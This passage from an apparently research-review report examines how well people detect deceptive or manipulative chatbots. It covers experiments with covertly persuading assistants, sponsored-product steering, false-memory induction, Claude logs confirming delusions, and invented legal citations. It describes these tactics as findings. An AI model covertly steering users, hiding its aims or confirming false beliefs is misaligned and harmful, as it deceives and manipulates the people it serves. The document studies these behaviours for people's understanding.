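Players found the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6%. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of about 2.45 percentage points, so the players' result is about 2.7 standard errors above chance. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large if the sessions were independent. However, players shared a computer station and could replay a scenario, so if some of them played several times, the true uncertainty is larger.

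The players did only slightly better than guessing. Their d′, calculated as √2 × z(share correct) for a choice between two sources, was about 0.24, the same as the average for people judging strangers' lies.

The chatbots' replies contained clues that most players seem to have missed:

| Feature of the replies | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 75.1 words | 70.7 words |
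| Replies with hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per reply | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The deceptive chatbot gave slightly shorter and more hedged replies. It was also less helpful, often answering a question with another question. Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on these features, and it identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of sessions.

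The classifier had an advantage over the players because it learned from hundreds of sessions labelled with the correct answer. A player saw only a handful of replies and didn't find out which chatbot was lying until the end. Players couldn't be expected to notice a four-word difference in length, and always choosing the chatbot that wrote less would have been right 60.8% of the time, only about four percentage points better than the players did. The hedging and the questions were more useful clues.

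Players mostly tried to test what the chatbots knew. In 65% of sessions they asked both chatbots similar questions, which made no clear difference to how often they were right. Those who asked about details such as timestamps did no better than those who didn't. Players who directly accused a chatbot of lying were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Using all eight questions didn't help either.

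These strategies were unlikely to work because both chatbots knew the facts of the case and the player had no independent way to check an alibi. The game therefore tests whether people can spot a dishonest source, but provides little evidence about whether they can spot a false claim on a subject they know.

Levine's work gives reason to doubt that a speaker's manner reveals much about honesty, but here the chatbot's manner revealed more than the players' questions about facts did. These clues may be specific to this model and these prompts, and someone who knew about them could tell the chatbot to stop hedging.

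### When people expect an ordinary assistant

The 15 participants in Lit and colleagues' study thought they were testing a new security chatbot, and were not told that a model giving bad advice would take over partway through. Eight followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. (Lit and colleagues also count 16 tasks completed using bad advice, fewer than the 20 or so these figures imply.) Nobody reported suspecting the set-up before the researchers revealed it.

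Participants were better at noticing that particular advice was bad. The researchers classed them as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 tasks with the good model and 11 of 28 with the bad one, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. This figure is rough because the researchers classified middling ratings partly by whether participants had followed the advice. The comparison is also limited because the bad model always came last.

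Whether participants noticed misleading advice depended on what they already knew. Most distrusted the advice to turn off the screen lock or leave a work laptop unencrypted. They were more willing to run two antivirus programs at once, which is a mistake but sounds like extra protection. Few knew enough about firewalls to see why they shouldn't open the ports the chatbot recommended opening.

Some participants followed advice they doubted because they had no alternative. One asked the chatbot to justify its password advice, got no good reason, and still made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. Others seem to have confused accurate directions with good advice. The bad chatbot could correctly explain where to find a Windows setting, and this sometimes raised people's trust even when its advice about the setting was wrong. When participants did notice a problem, they could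 still take it for an error rather than deception. One thought the chatbot was trying to maximise the time before the screen locked and "forgetting the security".

This study had few participants and no neutral chatbot for comparison in the final tasks, so it is better evidence of why people miss bad advice than of how often they do. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three chatbots in a randomised experiment with 233 people. One tried to help the user, one secretly aimed to steer the user toward a harmful option, and one had the same kind of aim plus a set of psychological tactics. Participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones.

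| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option | Found the chatbot helpful | Mentioned hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, financial | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Hidden aim, financial | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, financial | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Neutral, emotional | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim, emotional | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, emotional | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

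The first column shows shares of decisions, and the other columns show shares of people. The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates for the financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, since most found the manipulative chatbots helpful. But people can find a chatbot helpful and still know that it is trying to influence them. The comments about hidden influence are more direct evidence of whether participants noticed. Participants made them without being asked about ulterior motives, so the percentages are probably minimums. Few participants raised the possibility of deception unprompted, as truth-default theory predicts.

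The psychological tactics did not make the chatbot more effective at steering decisions, but they may have made its influence easier to notice in the financial situations. There, about 5 of 38 people mentioned hidden influence without the tactics and about 11 of 38 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. For emotional problems, the three chatbots did not differ significantly in how often people mentioned hidden influence.

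### Moral judgements and memories

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference from ratings. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to judge eight situations, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of these judgements, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their mind. After the other four, they talked with a chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

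The persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter judgement if the first rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5. Among the 26 people with complete data for the stricter direction, average ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and were 4.67 two weeks later. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, ratings in the lenient direction fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

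Part of this change could be regression to the mean, in which people who first give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one later. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean would look like persuasion. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because their first ratings averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this explanation out with further analyses.

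Participants did not rate the persuasive chatbot as significantly more or less likeable or convincing than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But the study did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. They could have recognised that it was arguing for leniency and still liked it as much as the one that talked about pets.

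Moral judgements also have no agreed correct answer, so participants had no clearly false claim to spot. Claims about a past event can be false, but the conversation can damage the memory a person would use to check them. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) gives an example from an interview about a robbery. The robbers had arrived on foot, but the chatbot suggested that they came by car. When the witness went along with this, the chatbot confirmed it and explained why the detail mattered. A witness who now remembers a car will find that the chatbot's claim matches their memory.

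### Advertising inside the conversation

A shopping assistant can mislead people about its impartiality without making false statements about the products. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels. Participants first had up to ten minutes to question an assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers randomly chose which novel the assistant would promote and told it to do so subtly and without lying.

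Switching the promoted book changed which book about 36% of participants chose. This is equivalent to 68% choosing the promoted book, compared with 50% if the promotion had no effect. Nobody had to pay for the book, so participants may have been easier to persuade than they would be in a shop.

Most participants noticed the promotion, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. When asked afterwards, about 61% thought the assistant had tried to influence their choice, and 96% of those correctly named the book it was promoting. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that only 38% thought the assistant was biased, but in the original paper 38.8% is the share who did not notice.

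Participants had help noticing the assistant's bias. The instructions said that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and participants could earn a £2 bonus for correctly answering the questions about its influence. The 61% may include people who would have called any shopping assistant biased, because every assistant promoted a book. But people who were guessing would have named the right book only half the time.

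*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger and more realistic experiment in which far fewer people noticed. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, either by using an ordinary search page or by talking with one of five leading models. The software internally marked a random one in five of the displayed books as sponsored.

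| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who reported no bias. When the chatbot was told to persuade, most people did not notice any bias, as only 22.3% reported it. Of the books those people named, 80% were sponsored.

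Some people report bias even when a chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues' figures imply that about 10% of users reported bias in the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Instructing a chatbot to persuade users thus raised reports of bias by only about 12 percentage points, but raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 points.

Checking the chatbots' statements would not have helped shoppers much, because clear fabrications were only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The chatbots praised sponsored books, described them at greater length and attached more caveats to the alternatives. Caveats and unenthusiastic descriptions of the other books were the strongest predictors of success, although Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics at random. To notice this kind of bias, a shopper would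 have to compare how the chatbot treated different books.

Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. It also made the chatbot less persuasive, largely because the chatbot described the other books more fairly. Weaker bias is harder to notice, which limits how much a chatbot can influence users without being detected.

People may also find it easier to notice bias against their own views. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Overall, fewer than 20% of participants considered the assistant biased, compared with 30% of those whose earlier opinion it contradicted. Participants' opinions also moved toward the assistant's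 side.

### Eight weeks of covert political argument

All these experiments measured what users noticed after one session, but a regular user might notice a pattern over time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot they had designed for everyday use. After four weeks, it began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers had told it to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs.

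Other users used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The table shows the effects of both kinds of persuasion, in standard deviations except where marked.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on basic income | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
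| Rating of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rating of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 | 1.28 |

Users noticed the covert persuasion, but only slightly. When asked to rate how much the chatbot tried to persuade them on a five-point scale, they rated it about 0.13 points higher than users of the ordinary chatbot did. However, 40% of them never had a conversation in which basic income came up, so those who did hear the arguments about it must have noticed more than the average suggests.

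The covert arguments were less noticeable mainly because there were so few of them. The open conversation changed the rating for trying to persuade about 4.3 times as much as it changed opinion (1.55 compared with 0.36). For covert persuasion, the ratio was about 3.8. These ratios can't be compared closely because the confidence interval for covert persuasion's effect on opinion reaches zero. Still, there is no sign that spreading arguments over weeks let the chatbot change opinions much more without raising suspicion.

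Covert persuasion had no detectable effect on trust in the platform. Users of the persuasive chatbot also sent about as many messages as other users, but they were slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore not have shown that they had noticed something. People who trusted the platform before the persuasion began were moved somewhat more (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

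The experiment is less informative about false beliefs, because basic income is a policy question. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

### Noticing the influence and following it anyway

In Werner and colleagues' experiment, a biased chatbot influenced even participants who had noticed its attempts to influence them. The effect seemed stronger among those who had not noticed, but the evidence for a difference was weak. The researchers asked about the chatbot's influence after participants had chosen, so some may have noticed it only when they read the question.

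Salvi and colleagues provide a better test because they randomly assigned who was told about the promotion. One group was warned before choosing that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a label on each sponsored book. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who got no warning or labels. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant. Its margin of error is about 7 points, so the warning and labels could have reduced the chatbot's effect on choices by up to 12 or 13 points, but most of the effect would have remained.

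The detection score in this group was still only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot was arguing. Some may also have thought a chatbot that openly labels its promotions isn't biased, in which case the score would underestimate how many understood what was happening.

Learning which books were sponsored had a small effect on participants' decisions. They could keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, and they decided once before the researchers told them about the sponsorship and again afterward. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with about 1 point in the search group.

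A user can reasonably keep following a biased adviser. A reader who knows that an assistant favours one novel can't conclude from that alone that the other is better, and an openly one-sided argument about basic income may still contain good points.

People have something more definite to act on when they spot a false claim. One participant in Lit and colleagues' study knew that a computer should run only one antivirus program and ignored the chatbot's advice to install two. The participant still rated their trust in the chatbot three out of five, partly because it answered other questions about the software well.

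## Surveys, usage records and documented cases

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew which of the chatbot's claims were false. Nobody keeps a record of which claims are false in everyday use. Surveys show what people say about their trust and habits, chat logs show what they typed, and court records show some of the mistakes that somebody caught. None of these sources measures what share of a chatbot's false claims users accept.

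### Stated trust and stated use

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*. It found that 49% used chatbots, including about a quarter who did so daily, and roughly four in ten used them to search for information.

About three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% said chatbots make them less informed. If everyone in the first group uses chatbots, they make up about six in ten users. These answers come close to measuring perceived informativeness, but they cover all of a person's chatbot use at once, and someone who was misled without noticing could also say that chatbots help keep them informed.

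Pew also found that about one in five people were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot. This doesn't show how confident they were in spotting errors, since a person can be good at getting answers from a chatbot and still miss the mistakes in them. General opinions of AI are also a poor guide to how much people rely on it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%), yet about half of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society.

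The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, asked more directly about trust in what chatbots say, but only about news. According to its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The UK figures come from Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. An earlier six-country survey by the institute, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), covered trust in particular brands.

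| Survey | Stated trust | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2026 | 20% trust news from chatbots | 10% get news from chatbots each week |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | 6% trust answers from chatbots | 4% get news from chatbots |
| Six countries, 2025 | 29% trust ChatGPT | 34% use generative AI each week |

In the six countries, more people used generative AI than trusted ChatGPT, the most trusted brand. For news, more people trusted chatbots than used them. The worldwide figures also suggest that the people who use chatbots for news are often not the ones who trust them. The overall 20% is consistent with the other two percentages if "users" means the tenth of respondents who get news from chatbots weekly. If so, more than half of users did not say they trusted that news, and more than three-quarters of the people who did trust it were not weekly users.

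Trust and use are still correlated, both across countries and among individuals. The Reuters Institute suggests that trust influences whether people choose chatbots for news at all. But people may also come to trust a chatbot because they have used it and liked the results.

People differ in how often they say they check AI answers against their sources. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The chatbot figure is low mostly because only 9% of people in those places get news from chatbots, so the 4% amounts to roughly four in ten users. In the 2025 survey, half of the people who saw AI-generated search answers trusted them. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

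Clicking on links is an imperfect measure of whether people check a chatbot's answers. Among chatbot users who clicked through to news sources, 51% said they wanted more detail, although they were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news. People can also check an answer without clicking its links. The Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember what they do or give the response that sounds more responsible.

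### The errors that users noticed

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States about misleading answers they had received, then interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. The researchers call any false, inaccurate or misleading output "deceptive", including ordinary errors.

Participants most often complained about oversimplified answers, which 54% had encountered, and outdated ones (42%). Fewer reported fabricated answers. This ranking depends on which errors people can recognise as well as which errors ChatGPT makes. Anyone who follows the news may spot an outdated answer, but a plausible fabrication is much harder to spot. One interviewee, a marketing manager, caught an error in her own field when she asked for a list of leading figures in marketing and received a mixture of real and made-up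 people.

The survey was open only to people who said they had received deceptive answers. It therefore can't show how many ChatGPT users have noticed a misleading answer, and it leaves out everyone who was misled and never realised. Even among the respondents, only 9% always checked ChatGPT's answers, and 44% checked occasionally.

After a deceptive answer, 54% of participants carried on using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. The 7% figure is probably too low, because participants had to have used ChatGPT in the previous six months, which excluded anyone who had stopped before then. People who checked every answer were more likely to cut back. They may have found more errors or been warier from the start.

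The interviews show more clearly how people responded. Eight of the 12 interviewees used ChatGPT less for the kind of task it had got wrong. Three others said they didn't change their use because they gave it simple tasks where errors were easy to see. Most decided whether to check an answer by how much it mattered. Only one, a solicitor, said he checked almost every answer in detail, but he admitted that on unfamiliar subjects "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth."

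Four interviewees trusted the tool less after they found errors. Others, including two who had started with little trust, came to trust it more as they saw its advantages. But someone who finds that ChatGPT saves an hour on a newsletter has learned little about whether its facts are right. Unlike people who received feedback in the experiments on repeated advice, these users had to find the errors themselves.

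Surveys of this kind count only the errors that people notice. If 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and a user notices five, the user can report at most five. If a new version makes the same number of errors but words them more convincingly, the user may notice only two, and the survey will make the chatbot look more accurate. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found a similar problem among people evaluating chatbot answers for a study. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass.

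### What 1.5 million conversations show

Chat logs don't depend on what users remember or choose to report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The most relevant scale, "reality distortion potential", measures the risk that a conversation will leave the user with a false picture of the world. In a severe case, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. Other scales covered users who let Claude make their moral judgements or personal decisions.

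Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief.

These percentages don't measure how often users accept false claims. A user who believes a wrong answer and closes the window leaves no sign of having believed it, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figure for adopted beliefs as a lower bound. The model that rated the conversations could miss a plausible error, just as a user could. It may also have rated some cases too severely. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count toward that figure. Because severe cases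 are so rare, a few such mistakes could change their rate considerably.

When Claude contributed to a distorted picture, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were following them. Claude treated ordinary events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built on its answers. Few tested their beliefs against other evidence. This fits the experiments in which agreeable chatbots mainly strengthened views people already held.

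The logs contain no trust ratings, but the researchers tracked how far users treated Claude as an authority, for example by writing "you know better than me". Reality distortion, the other risks and signs that the user had been affected were all more common in conversations where users deferred more. Deference could be a result of such conversations as well as a cause, since someone may start to defer to a chatbot after it has repeatedly confirmed their suspicions.

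Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that seemed to go against their own values, for instance by sending a former partner a message it had drafted.

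The researchers compared different conversations and didn't follow the same users over time, so the ratings don't show that people liked the advice at first and regretted it later. The way the researchers identified these cases also partly explains the ratings. They counted comments such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would write, as evidence of a false belief, and comments such as "it wasn't me" as evidence of a regretted action. The ratings do show that a thumbs up is no evidence that a chatbot has told someone the truth.

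### Invented citations in court

When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the opposing side or the judge can check whether it exists. Surveys and chat logs have no such outside authority to establish that a chatbot's output was false. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some cases where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

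The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The two earliest counts in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

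| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger was suing the airline Avianca, which had asked the court to dismiss his injury claim. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply because, they later said, their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations.

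When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained further false citations. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after others raised the problem.

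The case received wide publicity, but legal professionals have kept making the same mistake. In late 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent that reportedly came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". ChatGPT has also made up police testimony, according to the Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

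These cases prove that people with professional training and a great deal to lose sometimes accept false output. They can't show how often, because calculating a rate would require the total number of false citations that chatbots gave to lawyers and litigants, including those the recipients caught. The 2,184 filings would mean that people let through about one in 100 if the total were 220,000, or about one in two if it were 4,400. The database also omits any false citation that nobody in the courtroom noticed.

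The growth in cases is hard to interpret because it could reflect more people using AI for legal work or more careful checking by judges and opponents. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database records court decisions, so it would seldom include an old filing whose false citations nobody questioned at the time.

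Counts also depend on what people include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's running total of suspected and confirmed UK cases had reached 100 in October 2026. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 affected cases for 2026 in published judgments from England and Wales, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Bureau included undisclosed uses of AI as well as invented law.

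The errors on these lists are also among the easiest to prove. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which analyzed incidents up to mid-December 2025, found that fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. A search will usually show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a chatbot has misdescribed it. Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, which a judge may have no reason to mention.

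The decisions also do not show that trust in AI caused the mistakes. A lawyer may file a false citation because they trusted the chatbot, ran out of time or never read the draft. Someone without a lawyer may doubt the chatbot's answer but use it anyway because they have nobody else to ask.

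## Trials of warnings, checking tools and opposing AI advisers

People who can't spot a misleading answer by themselves might spot one with help. Researchers have tried confidence labels, web search, AI fact-checks, practice sessions and a second AI that argues the other side. An aid works if it raises d′ rather than only making people more sceptical of everything.

Feedback on the correct answers has worked best so far, but someone has to know those answers. General disclaimers and advance warnings about AI have had little effect on their own, and instructing a chatbot to be accurate helps only if the people running it choose to do so.

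### Confidence labels and sources

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer, such as watering the plant every day. A control group saw only the answer, and everyone else also saw one of five indicators:

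- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a larger speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels at random, so the labels carried no information about whether an answer was right. The experiment can therefore show how much weight people give to a label, but not whether accurate labels help. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. This gap did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Actual correctness made a similarly small difference, with right answers averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

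If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong answer a low-confidence one, the two effects would add up. By a rough estimate, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would double from about 0.15 to 0.30 points, equivalent to d′ rising from about 0.17 to 0.34. People would improve but still be poor judges. These participants saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make. Regular users might give labels more weight once they had found them reliable.

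Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted chatbots with confidence labels or source icons slightly more than chatbots with percentages. Afterwards, the type of indicator made no significant difference. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell most when a wrong answer was marked as high confidence.

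People also disagree about what the labels mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, which would give a user less reason to check it themselves.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer is more specific, but it may mainly make people more sceptical. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

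### Web search beside the chatbot

Users can often check an answer by opening another tab. *The Decision to Verify* tested how well this works with 199 people and six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a warm or a neutral chatbot, and about half of these answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a search button or visit any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

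Of the 199 participants, only 13% never questioned the chatbot or opened another page. Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Ordinary web pages were opened for all six questions by 82 participants, while 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Participants opened ordinary web pages more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

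People checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers at rates that did not detectably differ.

Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate either. One likely reason is that the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results. Bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in 2001 and Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became better known, and several websites wrongly describe it as the first. A participant who doubted the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" could easily find a page that confirmed it. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and the researchers suspect that one page agreeing with the chatbot often satisfied them.

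People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall. But they were no more accurate on questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have caused their higher accuracy.

The paper's statistical models show what was associated with agreeing with the chatbot. The table gives each coefficient as the factor by which the odds of agreement change.

| Difference between participants or chatbots | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
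|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 1.9 (not significant) | 2.1 |
| Trust in chatbots one standard deviation higher | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Familiarity with the topic one standard deviation higher | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Question seemed harder for the chatbot, by one standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The paper emphasises that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, because only that effect was statistically significant. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and just missed significance (p = 0.057). So warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without much changing how well they told right from wrong. Trust, familiarity and perceived difficulty follow the same pattern. Participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have rated a question as hard for the chatbot because they had already decided that its answer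 was wrong.

Knowledge of AI seemed more useful. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of finding the right answer were 1.5 times as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token". These people did not do significantly worse when the chatbot was right. This is a correlation, and people who know such terms may also be better at searching.

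Participants continued to accept wrong answers even though they could all have checked them by searching the web. Because everyone could search, the experiment can't show how much searching helped.

### Fact-checks written by an AI

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model can decrease news discernment*, showed 1,548 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a ChatGPT fact-check under every headline, some could click to see it, and a control group saw none. Within each group, some people said whether they believed each headline and others said whether they would share it.

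ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labelling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers on 13.

The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 percentage points lower with compulsory fact-checks than without them, and 0.3 points lower with optional ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. But compulsory fact-checks lowered belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false by 12.75 points, and raised belief in the false headlines for which it gave an uncertain answer by 9.1 points. The first result rests on four headlines and the second on two.

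People in the optional group were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline when they had opened its fact-check than when they hadn't. They may have opened fact-checks mostly for headlines they already found plausible, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the fact-checks misled them.

Wrong labels also lowered belief in true headlines in Danry and colleagues' later experiment. In both experiments, many people moved toward the AI's verdict whether or not it was correct, so the benefit of such a fact-check depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. A newer model that can search the web should mislabel fewer true headlines than ChatGPT did in 2023, but people may have just as much trouble spotting its remaining mistakes.

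### Practice with an accurate chatbot

A chatbot that explains its reasoning might teach people to judge the next claim without help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

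Accuracy was 21 points higher after the discussions than before them. Participants who had been wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and those who had been right kept it in almost 99%. But the researchers had tested the chatbot beforehand and removed the six items it got wrong, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored 100%. The gain is therefore evidence that people will follow good advice, but not that they would have rejected bad advice.

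The improvement didn't carry over to new items. At the start of the last session, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on the items they judged alone after talking with the chatbot fell by 15.3 points between the first and last sessions.

Almost all of that decline came from fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants were accepting more fakes without accepting more real news, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

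Rani and colleagues suggest that participants had come to depend on the chatbot, but the study had no group that did the same task without AI. Participants may have grown tired or bored, especially since the sharp decline appeared only at the end of each session. Of the 105 people who began, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The results are stronger evidence that practice did not build lasting skill than that the chatbot damaged people's skills.

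Eighteen participants who were sceptical of the chatbot at the start of the study later said that it had taught them to identify false information, although unaided accuracy had not improved across the group.

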